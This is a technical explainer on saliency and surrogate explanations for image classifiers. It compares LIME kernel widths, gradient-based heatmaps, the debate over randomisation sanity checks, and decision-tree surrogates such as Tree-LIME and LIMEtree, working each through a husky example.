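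The kernel width changes the limit itself. Let $D^2$ be the number of covered segments in the husky picture. The weighted linear fit then gives these coefficients:

| Kernel width $\sigma$ | Head | Body | Snow | Prediction for body and snow (true score 0.70) | Prediction for body only (true score 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (equal weights) | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
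| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

As the kernel narrows, the coefficients approach those of occlusion, which compares the original only with versions that have one part covered. The surrogate becomes more accurate for the complete picture and for the one with only the head covered, but much less accurate for the empty picture and for those that show only the body or only the snow. Neither a very narrow nor a very wide kernel is wrong, but the head's importance differs by a factor of almost three between them, and heatmaps are normally shown without the kernel width.

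A narrow kernel also wastes samples. With 50 segments and a width of 1 on the same scale, a copy with 20 segments covered gets about 148 times the weight of one with 25 covered. The few copies with the fewest segments covered then determine the fit, and these copies would be different in another random draw.

Telnoff and colleagues list S-LIME, DLIME, BayLIME and GLIME among the many proposed repairs, which change the sampling, the neighbourhood, the surrogate or the weights. They observe that such work usually improves one component at a time. Their results suggest that using fewer segments, suited to the material, is a simpler measure. Repeating the explanation with fresh samples takes only computing time and shows which segments keep their rank. It can't reveal an error that every run shares, such as a fill that leaves snow looking like snow, so a careful user would also vary the fill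 and the segments. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind published heatmaps.

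## What can be learned from the classifier's gradients?

Covering a segment changes part of the image drastically and shows the effect on the score. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and does so for every pixel at once. If raising one colour value of a pixel by a tiny amount raises the score for "husky" by three times that amount, the gradient at that value is 3. A negative gradient means that the score would fall. For an image $x$ with class score $S(x)$ and a small change $\delta$,

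$$S(x + \delta) \approx S(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

The gradient's approximation is reliable only for small changes to the image. Occlusion makes larger changes, such as painting a husky's head grey, so a gradient heatmap and an occlusion heatmap of the same photograph can differ even though both are correct.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The plain gradient method displays the values $\partial S / \partial x_i$ as a heatmap. They are easiest to interpret for a linear model. Take $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ and a picture of two pixels with brightness 0.1 and 0.9. The gradients are 3 and 1 for this picture and every other, so the first pixel looks three times as important. Yet it supplies only 0.3 of the total score of 1.2, and the second supplies 0.9. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel value by its gradient to measure this contribution:

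$$E_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

The products are 0.3 and 0.9, which add up to the score. But a black pixel has the value zero, so its product is always zero, even if the classifier relies on that part of the picture being dark.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Neural networks are not linear, and a score can stop responding to a feature that produced it. This is called saturation. A very small ReLU network can compute the function

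$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the score depends entirely on $x$ and would drop to 0 if $x$ did. Adebayo and colleagues mention gradient times input as a possible remedy for saturation, but here it gives 2 × 0, which is still 0.

Integrated Gradients takes the gradient at many points between the image and a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any evidence. It averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between image and baseline:

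$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The gradient of $f$ is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole score.

A dark region in a plain gradient heatmap is one where a slight change would hardly move the classifier's score, but the score may still depend on that region. For example, a husky's head could be so clear that making it slightly clearer or fainter has no effect on the score, even though removing it would change the score.

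Explaining the probability rather than the logit adds another source of saturation. The slope of a softmax probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1 - p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but about 0.01 at 0.99. A heatmap of the probability's gradient therefore fades as the probability approaches 1, even if the logit remains just as sensitive to the image.

Saturation also occurs when two features can replace each other, as the husky's head can replace the body and snow. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, with both inputs equal to 1. Both gradients are zero. Occlusion also gives zero for each input, because the other alone keeps the score at 1. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero gives each input 0.5. These values attribute the score to both inputs but don't show that either alone would have been enough.

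### The choice of baseline

The values from Integrated Gradients add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score, much as Shapley values do. Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, so the total is approximate.

The explanation depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the one-input example is 1 instead of 0, the gradient is zero between the baseline and $x = 2$, so the explanation is zero too. This is correct because 1 and 2 have the same score, but a reader who sees only the heatmap can't tell which baseline was used.

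For images, the usual baseline is entirely black, so any pixel that is black in the photograph receives a score of exactly zero, as with gradient times input. A black baseline would be a poor choice for the photograph of sheep in which a network detected a cow, because the evidence for "cow" seemed to be a black sheep. Sarpong and Commey list other options, including the average image, images drawn from the training data and a blurred copy of the photograph. Each has the same role as the fill in a covering method, and choosing one involves a similar decision about how to represent absence.

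### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient heatmaps often look like scattered dots. Each ReLU unit switches on or off as its input crosses zero, so the gradient can jump between two pictures that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes a heatmap for each noisy copy and averages the $N$ results:

$$E_{\text{SmoothGrad}}(x) = \frac{E(x + \varepsilon_1) + E(x + \varepsilon_2) + \dots + E(x + \varepsilon_N)}{N}$$

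Here $E$ is any explanation method, usually the plain gradient, and each $\varepsilon$ is a new sample of normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is the noise level. Averaging suppresses dots that appear in only a few copies.

SmoothGrad helps with saturation only if the noise reaches beyond the flat part of the function. In the one-input example, a noisy copy has a gradient of 1 if it falls below 1 and 0 otherwise. With a noise level of 0.5, about 2% of copies fall below 1, so SmoothGrad gives an average gradient of roughly 0.02. With a noise level of 1, it gives 0.16. The smoother heatmap is an average over a neighbourhood of the image, and the user chooses its size.

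### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids much of the noise by working at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. This layer consists of many feature maps, each a coarse grid that records where in the picture a certain pattern appears. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i, j)$ and $Z$ is the number of positions, Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over each map and then adds up the maps with these averages as weights:

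$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

Suppose one feature map responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to wheels and has a weight of −0.2. At a position where the maps have values of 4 and 1, their weighted sum is 1.8. At a position with values of 0 and 3, it is −0.6, which the final ReLU turns into zero, so Grad-CAM doesn't show evidence against the label.

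Grad-CAM's grid is often only 7 by 7 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and software enlarges it to the size of the photograph. This enlargement produces the smooth blobs in the heatmap, so their outlines show little about the exact shape of the evidence. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the heatmap by the output of Guided Backprop, so it shares that method's weaknesses.

### Cost and access

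A plain gradient needs one forward pass to compute the score and one backward pass, which takes a small multiple of the forward pass's work. Covering methods need many forward passes but no backward pass. The table compares the methods, using the previous section's settings for those that only query the classifier. The second column gives the result for $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, where 0 means that $x$ is covered.

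| Method | Result at $x = 2$ | Work for one heatmap | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Network and weights |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Network and weights |
| Integrated Gradients from 0 | 1 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per step | Network and weights |
| SmoothGrad, noise level 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per noisy copy | Network and weights |
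| Grad-CAM | Not defined | 1 forward and part of 1 backward pass | Network with a convolutional layer |
| Occlusion | 1 | 441 queries | Outputs only |
| LIME | 1 | 1,000 queries | Outputs only |
| RISE | 1 | 4,000 to 8,000 queries | Outputs only |

The advantage is greatest for the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients with 300 steps would take about as much computation as occlusion, or more, because each step includes a backward pass.

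Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, call plain gradients and Integrated Gradients model-agnostic, but these methods apply only to differentiable models whose weights are available. An auditor without the weights could estimate a gradient by slightly changing each of a small photograph's 150,528 numbers, one at a time. This would take 150,529 queries, far more than RISE needs, and the tiny changes in score might disappear if the service rounds its probabilities.

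### The randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests to check whether a heatmap depends on what a classifier has learned. In one of them, Guided Backprop still produced an outline of the junco after the network's learning had been destroyed.

For the junco image, the model randomisation test replaced Inception's weights with random ones in 17 stages, working backwards from the output. Another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest unchanged. The data randomisation test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise more than 95% of its training labels but does no better than chance on new images. If someone assigned the diagnoses for a set of CT scans at random and the explanation stayed the same, it could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

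Adebayo and colleagues ran the model test on Inception and on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes). They ran the data test on the smaller networks. They compared heatmaps by eye and with several measures, including rank correlation, which measures how similarly two heatmaps rank the pixels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, and SmoothGrad heatmaps also changed substantially when the labels were random. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients depended on how the heatmaps were compared. The bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the rank correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost immediately.

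The bird remained visible because both methods involve multiplying by the picture. A photograph multiplied by random numbers still shows its bright and dark areas, so a viewer can recognise the object in a heatmap that contains no information about the classifier.

Outlines can also appear without any multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter followed by ReLU units. Its gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are on. The pattern of active units is the same everywhere across an even surface, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the heatmap even if the filter is random.

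### Objections to the tests

An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that random and trained networks produced similar explanations. In their reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) argued that, for Integrated Gradients on MNIST, the similarity came from how the researchers measured it. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST picture are black, and Integrated Gradients gives them a value of zero for any network, so two heatmaps automatically agree on them. Leaving out these pixels reduced the correlation to about 0.4, roughly what they got by multiplying the same picture by two sets of random numbers. Keeping the black pixels and the signs of the heatmap values reduced it to zero. They did not claim to show that Integrated Gradients is trustworthy, and the later paper by Adebayo and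 colleagues did report signed correlations.

The choice of images can also affect the result of a sanity check. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a random network's heatmap may highlight the digit just as a trained network's should. They therefore built tasks in which the correct heatmap would differ from a random network's. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

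This shows that Guided Backprop can respond to learning, but someone examining an ordinary photograph of one centred bird still can't tell whether the outline reflects the classifier. The evidence for Guided Backprop is mainly example heatmaps from tasks designed to have a known answer.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two more technical problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. One involves the structural similarity index, which is commonly used to compare how two pictures vary from patch to patch. They proved that independent random noise gets a nearly perfect result on the check, because two noisy heatmaps have almost nothing in common. A method that ignored the classifier and drew random dots would pass easily. Plain gradients are noisy too, so their good results may partly reflect noise rather than fidelity to the classifier.

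The other problem is that randomising the last layers leaves much of the network intact. If the trained early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whether trained or random, and a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark in both cases. Strong signals from the early layers also tend to stay dominant. Binder and colleagues' theorem considers a unit with random weights that receives two equally large groups of signals, one at least ten times as strong as the other. If the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group has about a 3% chance of outweighing it. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. In ResNet-34, which has them, the class scores before and after a layer was randomised remained clearly correlated, so a faithful explanation should have remained partly similar as well.

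Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has an effect, but can't rank the methods that pass. They also found that Guided Backprop was better than plain gradients at identifying regions that lower the score when blurred, though it did worse than them in the randomisation test.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version averages the heatmaps of 50 noisy copies before comparing them. Gradient methods did worse under it, but the largest gap in structural similarity between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 for another. The second version randomises the whole network and measures how much the complexity $\xi$ of the heatmap increases:

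$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original heatmap, $\hat{e}$ is the one from the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the heatmap's values, which is high when they are spread evenly over many levels. This version ranked Guided Backprop above plain gradients and SmoothGrad. The repairs made the test only slightly more reliable. On a 0-to-1 reliability scale, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 settings, and the complexity-based version scored between 0.55 and 0.74.

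The heatmaps from every method that Hedström and colleagues tried changed at least somewhat when the network was randomized, so all the methods pass if any change is enough. Passing is then weak evidence, since freshly drawn random dots would pass too. To require a larger change, researchers need to know how much a faithful heatmap should change, which differs between networks and images.

The critics had a stake in the results. Sundararajan and Taly had helped develop Integrated Gradients, and several of Binder's coauthors had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that did poorly in such tests. But the arguments about black pixels and noise are mathematical, so anyone can check them.

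### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the test, with varying caution. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it in nearly its original form to a new kind of network and found that the heatmaps changed greatly. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the change shows only that the heatmaps depend on the weights. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the objections of Binder and colleagues and uses the test as one diagnostic among several.

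Choosing how to measure the effect of randomisation remains a serious difficulty. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports an explanation whose heatmaps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical apart from scale. Yet the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. RISE also had a cosine similarity of almost 1, although its ranking of the patches had deteriorated.

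The husky example shows how this can happen. RISE gave the head 0.85 and the body and snow 0.64 each. If RISE gave the snow 0.85 and the head and body 0.64 each for a randomised classifier, the most important segment would change from the head to the snow. The cosine similarity would still be 0.97, because it is dominated by the large part that all RISE values have in common.

A test of a crop-disease classifier shows that even a clear result can be hard to interpret. *FedXCrop* (2026) randomised a network in stages and compared heatmaps for 40 pictures from four apple classes. Randomising the final classification layer reduced the rank correlation of Grad-CAM heatmaps with the originals to 0.39. For SmoothGrad, the correlation was 0.75 at that stage and 0.81 after the next block was randomised, then fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 once earlier blocks were random too.

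*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and that its heatmaps largely reflect simple image structure, independent of what the classifier learned. But the later drop could mean that the heatmaps depended on what the earlier blocks had learned and changed when those blocks lost their training. Binder and colleagues described this ambiguity, and the figures alone don't resolve it.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proposes comparing the calculations behind the heatmaps instead of the heatmaps themselves. It treats a backward pass as a set of weighted paths through the network and measures the distance between a trained network's set and a randomised network's set. This distance can be large even when the two heatmaps look alike, but then it doesn't help someone who sees only the heatmaps.

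Both sides accept that an explanation should depend on the classifier it explains, but they have not settled how much a heatmap should change when part of the classifier changes, or how to measure that change. If a heatmap stays the same after the whole network is randomized, there is good reason to distrust the method on that kind of image, but a change in the heatmap is not enough reason to trust it.

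### What 65 students thought of gradient heatmaps

A network's training also affects how its gradients look. Bhusal and colleagues analysed a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, and showed that the difference between the plain gradients of two nearby images $x$ and $x'$ has an upper limit:

$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) \rVert \le \sup_z |H''(z)| \; \lVert w \rVert^2 \; \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

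The heatmap is more stable if $H$ bends less sharply or the weights are smaller. This result does not directly apply to deep ReLU networks, but it suggests that a smoother network might produce clearer heatmaps.

They trained networks in three ways. The first was ordinary training. The second was adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause as much error as possible, so that the network learns to resist such changes. The third combined adversarial training with a step that blurs the feature maps after an early block of layers.

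The researchers then showed plain gradient heatmaps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated heatmaps from all three kinds of network for 20 pictures, half from Fashion-MNIST and half from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The students did not know which network had produced each heatmap. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it led them to trust the classification. At the end, they saw the three heatmaps for a picture side by side and chose the easiest to understand.

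| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The students clearly preferred the heatmaps from adversarially trained networks. Smoothing improved sufficiency by a further 0.34 points but trust by only 0.06.

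However, the networks the students trusted more were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures. Those networks resisted deliberate attacks far better, which could be a good reason to trust them, but the students couldn't tell from a gradient heatmap how often a network was right or how well it withstood an attack.

The ratings don't show that the preferred heatmaps were more faithful. Bhusal and colleagues measured fidelity by removing the pixels that each heatmap marked as most important and recording how much the output degraded. For plain gradients, the three kinds of network scored 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24 on CIFAR-10, where higher is better. These differences are small next to the gap of more than a point in the ratings. The method was also the same for all three networks, so a noisy heatmap may have accurately shown the ordinary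 network's noisy gradient.

Some students praised the smoothed heatmaps for matching the object better, which is a judgement of plausibility rather than fidelity to the network. Ratings of sufficiency show whether people feel they understand a decision. Measuring whether they do understand it would have required a forward simulation test, in which people predict the network's label.

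## Can a small decision tree reproduce the classifier's behaviour around one image?

In the husky example, a small decision tree can represent the joint effect of body and snow, which LIME's linear surrogate misses, because each test in the tree depends on the results of earlier tests. Like the linear surrogate, the tree only imitates an existing classifier, whereas ProtoTree is a classifier that is itself a tree.

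### What a linear surrogate leaves out

An interaction between two segments is the gain from showing both, minus the gains from showing each one alone. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, use a general formula for it. For the body $B$, the snow $S$ and a set $T$ of other visible segments, it becomes

$$\Delta_{BS}\,v(T) = v(T \cup \{B,S\}) - v(T \cup \{B\}) - v(T \cup \{S\}) + v(T)$$

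With the head covered, the interaction is 0.70 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.05, or 0.55. With the head visible, it is 0.90 − 0.85 − 0.85 + 0.80, or zero. The classifier therefore depends on the combination of body and snow only when the head is covered.

In a linear surrogate, the interaction between two segments is always zero, because the gain from showing both is the sum of their coefficients. Using more samples or a different kernel width cannot change this.

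One remedy is to add a term for each pair of segments that counts only when both are visible. For the husky, this raises the number of coefficients from four to seven and $R^2$ from 0.85 to 0.96. The model still can't make the effect of body and snow depend on the head, which would require a term for all three. The number of terms also grows quickly. With 50 segments, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples.

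### Growing the tree for the husky

A regression tree predicts a number, and each of its end points, or leaves, holds the average score of the cases that reach it. *ShapShift* (2026) summarises the usual way to grow a tree, which is to split a leaf in two so that the new leaves have the lowest possible total impurity. For scores, impurity can be the sum of squared differences from the leaf's average.

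The eight versions of the husky picture have an impurity of 1.04 before any split. Testing whether the head is visible reduces it to 0.29, while testing the body or the snow would reduce it only to 0.97. The head therefore comes first. The four versions that show it all score within 0.05 of their average, so there is little to gain from splitting them further. The other four range from 0.05 to 0.70. Body and snow are tied as the next test, and the tree below uses the body:

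- Head visible: 0.85
- Head covered:
  - Body covered: 0.075
  - Body visible:
    - Snow covered: 0.10
    - Snow visible: 0.70

These four leaves reproduce the scores with an $R^2$ of about 0.99.

| Visible segments | Classifier | Linear fit | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body and snow | 0.90 | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| Head and body | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Head and snow | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Body and snow | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
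| Head only | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Body only | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Snow only | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.075 |
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.075 |

The tree needs all three levels to do this. Without the snow test, the leaf for "head covered, body visible" would hold 0.40, the average of 0.70 and 0.10, and $R^2$ would be 0.82, slightly worse than the linear fit.

The tie between body and snow also makes the tree's importance scores misleading. A common measure of a segment's importance in a tree is the total impurity that its tests remove. By this measure the head gets 72% of the total, the snow 17% and the body 10%. If the tree had tested the snow before the body, the last two figures would swap, although the classifier responds to body and snow identically.

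### A rule, a what-if answer and a counterfactual

Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a rule. The rule for the complete photograph is very short: if the head is visible, the score for "husky" is about 0.85, whichever other parts are covered.

People can also use the tree to answer what-if questions. To see what would happen with the head and the snow covered, they follow the path "head covered, body visible, snow covered" to 0.10, which is the classifier's actual score. A linear surrogate gives 0.24 for the same case.

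A counterfactual states what would have to be different for the outcome to change. Covering the head alone isn't enough, because the score stays at 0.70. The tree has two leaves with low scores, and the smallest covering that leads to either one is the head plus one other segment. So the picture would have lost its label if the head and either the body or the snow had been covered. These two coverings are also the tied answers in Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game.

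### More segments and more trees

Splitting one leaf at a time doesn't always find the best tree. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes that constructing an optimal tree is NP-complete, which in practice makes exact search too slow for all but small problems, so most methods rely on shortcuts. Splitting leaf by leaf, the usual shortcut, fails when no single split helps on its own. Suppose a score is high only if exactly one of two segments is visible. Splitting on either segment leaves two groups with the same average, so the first split appears useless even though it would make the next one useful.

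Many trees can capture more than a single tree can. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. *ProxySPEX* (2025) fitted boosted trees to the outputs of language models and found that the trees imitated the models much better than other surrogates did, including random forests. It attributes this to nested interactions, where a large group of words matters together and so do smaller groups within it. Boosted trees did less well in a simulation without nesting.

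Thies and colleagues applied boosted trees more widely, including to image classifiers. They use the fact that any tree can be written as a sum over its leaves. With 1 for a visible segment and 0 for a covered one, the husky tree is

$$g = 0.85\,H + 0.70\,(1-H)BS + 0.10\,(1-H)B(1-S) + 0.075\,(1-H)(1-B)$$

A decision tree can be written as a sum in which only one term is non-zero for any version of the picture. The method uses this sum to calculate the interactions in the tree exactly and quickly. Two segments can interact only if some path tests both, so most possible interactions are zero. On 54 datasets, the method estimated interactions with lower error than earlier methods. A linear model with interaction terms was competitive and sometimes better, but became impractical with many features. The boosted trees are meant for calculation, not for reading, and the reader still receives a list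 of segments and pairs of segments.

### Tree-LIME

Shi, Zhang and Fan (2019), in *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees*, kept LIME's procedure and replaced its linear model with a single tree. Their method, Tree-LIME, minimises the weighted squared error plus the depth of the tree:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \text{depth}(g)$$

The method starts with a one-level tree and adds levels until the error falls below a chosen limit or the tree reaches its maximum depth. For a photograph that Google's Inception network labelled as an African chameleon with a probability of 0.99, one path through the tree required three particular segments to be visible and led to a predicted probability of 0.991.

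They compared the two surrogates on one handwritten seven, classified by a random forest, and one photograph of a room, classified by Inception. The figures for the photograph were:

| Class | Inception | Linear surrogate | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table lamp | 0.479 | 0.626 | 0.431 |
| Studio couch | 0.420 | 0.681 | 0.468 |
| Pillow | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.019 |

The tree was closer for all three classes. For the seven, its error was zero and the linear model's was 0.05.

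This is weak evidence of fidelity because it comes from only two pictures, and the error is the difference between the surrogate's output and the classifier's on the original image only. A surrogate that output 0.90 for every version of the husky picture would have no error by this measure, but it would not show what the label depends on.

Shi and colleagues also claim that the trees are easier to understand and more efficient, but they did not test either claim with people. They relate efficiency to the time a user needs to grasp an explanation, but report how long the computer took to fit the surrogate. Fitting took 3 to 9 milliseconds for the trees on the photograph and 12 to 29 milliseconds for the linear models. Running the classifier on the altered copies takes far longer than fitting either one.

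### One tree for several classes

The linear surrogates for the room also gave "table lamp" and "studio couch" probabilities that add up to 1.31. This can happen because LIME fits a separate model for each class and does nothing to keep them consistent. Separate trees have a similar problem, since they may test different segments in a different order. Also, when a tree for one class predicts a probability below 0.5, the reader can't tell whether another class has a higher probability.

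LIMEtree, which Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach of the University of Bristol present in *LIMETREE*, fits one tree to several classes at once. Each leaf holds a probability for every class being explained. If $C$ is the set of these classes and $\omega$ is the weight of an altered picture $x'$, the tree's error is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\sum_{x'} \omega(x')} \sum_{x'} \omega(x') \; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{c \in C} \bigl(f_c(x') - g_c(x')\bigr)^2$$

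The factor of ½ keeps the error between 0 and 1, because the squared differences for one picture can sum to 2 when the classifier and the tree are each certain of a different class. With a single class, the factor is dropped. LIMEtree deepens the tree until the error falls to a level set by the user.

Sokol and Flach illustrate the method with a photograph of a dog and a tennis ball, divided into eight segments. The classifier gave "tennis ball" a probability of 99.28%, "golden retriever" 0.67% and "Labrador retriever" 0.04%. A two-level tree first tests whether the segment with the ball is visible. If it is, "tennis ball" is the most probable label whatever else is covered. If it isn't, the tree tests the segment with the dog's face. "Labrador retriever" is the most probable label when the face is covered, and "golden retriever" leads narrowly when it is visible.

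### The picture that stands for each leaf

That last leaf averages the scores of all 64 versions with the ball hidden and the face visible, and it rates the two breeds almost equally. Yet the classifier gave "golden retriever" 97% when only the ball was covered. This is a flaw because readers are most likely to imagine that picture, and an average over many heavily covered pictures can be far from its score.

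LIMEtree can correct this by choosing one picture to represent each leaf. Among all versions that reach leaf $t$, it takes the one with the most visible segments:

$$x'_{t} = \arg\max_{x'} \sum_{i=1}^{d} x'_i \quad \text{such that } x' \text{ reaches leaf } t$$

Each leaf has exactly one such picture, because every segment that the path doesn't test stays visible. LIMEtree then runs the classifier on that picture and replaces the leaf's averages with the result.

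In the husky tree, the complete photograph represents the leaf for "head visible", so the leaf's value changes from 0.85 to 0.90. The snow alone represents the leaf for "head and body covered", whose value changes from 0.075 to 0.10. The other two leaves contain only one version each, so their values stay the same. The tree now matches the classifier exactly on these four pictures, but it is less accurate overall. Its $R^2$ falls from 0.994 to 0.983, and its total squared error almost triples.

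Sokol and Flach prove that a relabelled tree agrees with the classifier on every representative picture and for every class explained. The proof is short, since the leaf contains a copy of the classifier's own answer. It has two conditions:

- The classifier must always give the same output for the same picture.
- Each string of ones and zeros must correspond to exactly one altered picture.

A fixed fill such as black satisfies the second condition, but a generative model that produces a different fill each time would not. Tables of numbers usually fail it too, because LIME-style methods sort each number into a range, and the range doesn't determine the original number. On a small wine dataset, the relabelled tree's error for the most probable class was about 19 times LIME's, even at full depth.

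The guarantee covers rules and counterfactuals that refer to the representative pictures, but not every what-if question. For the husky picture with only the snow covered, the relabelled tree predicts 0.90, but the classifier gives 0.85.

### The price of full fidelity

To make all what-if answers exact, the tree needs a separate leaf for every version of the picture. A picture with $d$ segments has $2^d$ versions, so the tree can need up to $2^d$ leaves. Each leaf then contains one version and its exact score, so the tree always agrees with the classifier on these versions. This proves full fidelity under the same two conditions.

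| Segments | Leaves in a complete tree |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ |

A complete tree for the husky is the table of eight scores in another form, so it simplifies nothing. The classifier must also score every version before the tree can be built, which makes LIME's common setting of 50 segments impractical. Sokol and Flach reply that a picture should have few segments anyway so that people can understand the explanation. In an earlier version of the paper, they suggest letting users merge segments into meaningful parts, such as a dog's ears or muzzle.

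They also argue that nobody has to look at the whole tree. A what-if answer or a counterfactual stays short however large the tree is, and a long rule about an image can be shown as a picture with some segments blacked out. This is a good defence of the large tree as a store of answers, but someone who can still query the classifier could ask it a single what-if question directly, as the earlier version acknowledges. The tree is more useful for searching, for example to find the smallest change that produces another label.

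Full fidelity also holds only for pictures with black patches. In the complete tree for the dog and ball, the most probable label is again "tennis ball" when black patches cover both the ball and a segment showing part of the dog, even though no ball is visible. The tree reproduces the classifier's behaviour, but the classifier may be reacting to the patches and may never behave this way with ordinary photographs.

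### Fidelity compared with LIME

Sokol and Flach tested LIMEtree on 1,659 photographs from ImageNet, 9,714 from CIFAR-10 and 9,665 from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They used a different neural network for each collection. For each picture they generated every possible combination of blacked-out segments, so there was no sampling error. LIME could use all the segments. The table gives the average error, multiplied by 100, for the three most probable classes together.

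| Surrogate | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.72 | 6.91 | 2.42 |
| Tree at 66% of full depth | 0.48 | 2.17 | 0.48 |
| Relabelled tree at 75% of full depth | 0.53 | 2.78 | 0.54 |
| Complete tree | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At about two thirds of full depth, the tree's error ranged from a third of LIME's to a fifth or less. For the top ImageNet class alone, LIME's error was 3.67 and the tree's was 0.60. Their square roots correspond to typical mistakes of about 0.19 and 0.08 in the predicted probability. Relabelling reduced accuracy somewhat even with a deeper tree, as it did for the husky. The zeros in the last row follow from the proof, not from an experiment.

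The way Sokol and Flach measure complexity favours the trees. They measure a tree by its depth and a linear model by its number of coefficients, so they describe a tree at 66% depth as less complex than LIME. With eight segments, that tree has about five levels. It can have 32 leaves and so 32 values for each class, while LIME has eight coefficients and a constant. A model with more adjustable values usually fits better.

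The earlier version, which used 100 ImageNet pictures, allows a fairer comparison. The ordinary tree needed at most a third of its full depth to match LIME, and the relabelled tree at most 55%. For a picture with nine segments, a third of full depth is three levels, which gives at most eight leaves, compared with LIME's ten numbers. This suggests that a tree about the same size as a linear model is roughly as faithful, and that a larger tree is considerably more faithful. The linear model can't be improved by making it larger, because it already uses every segment.

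### The pilot study

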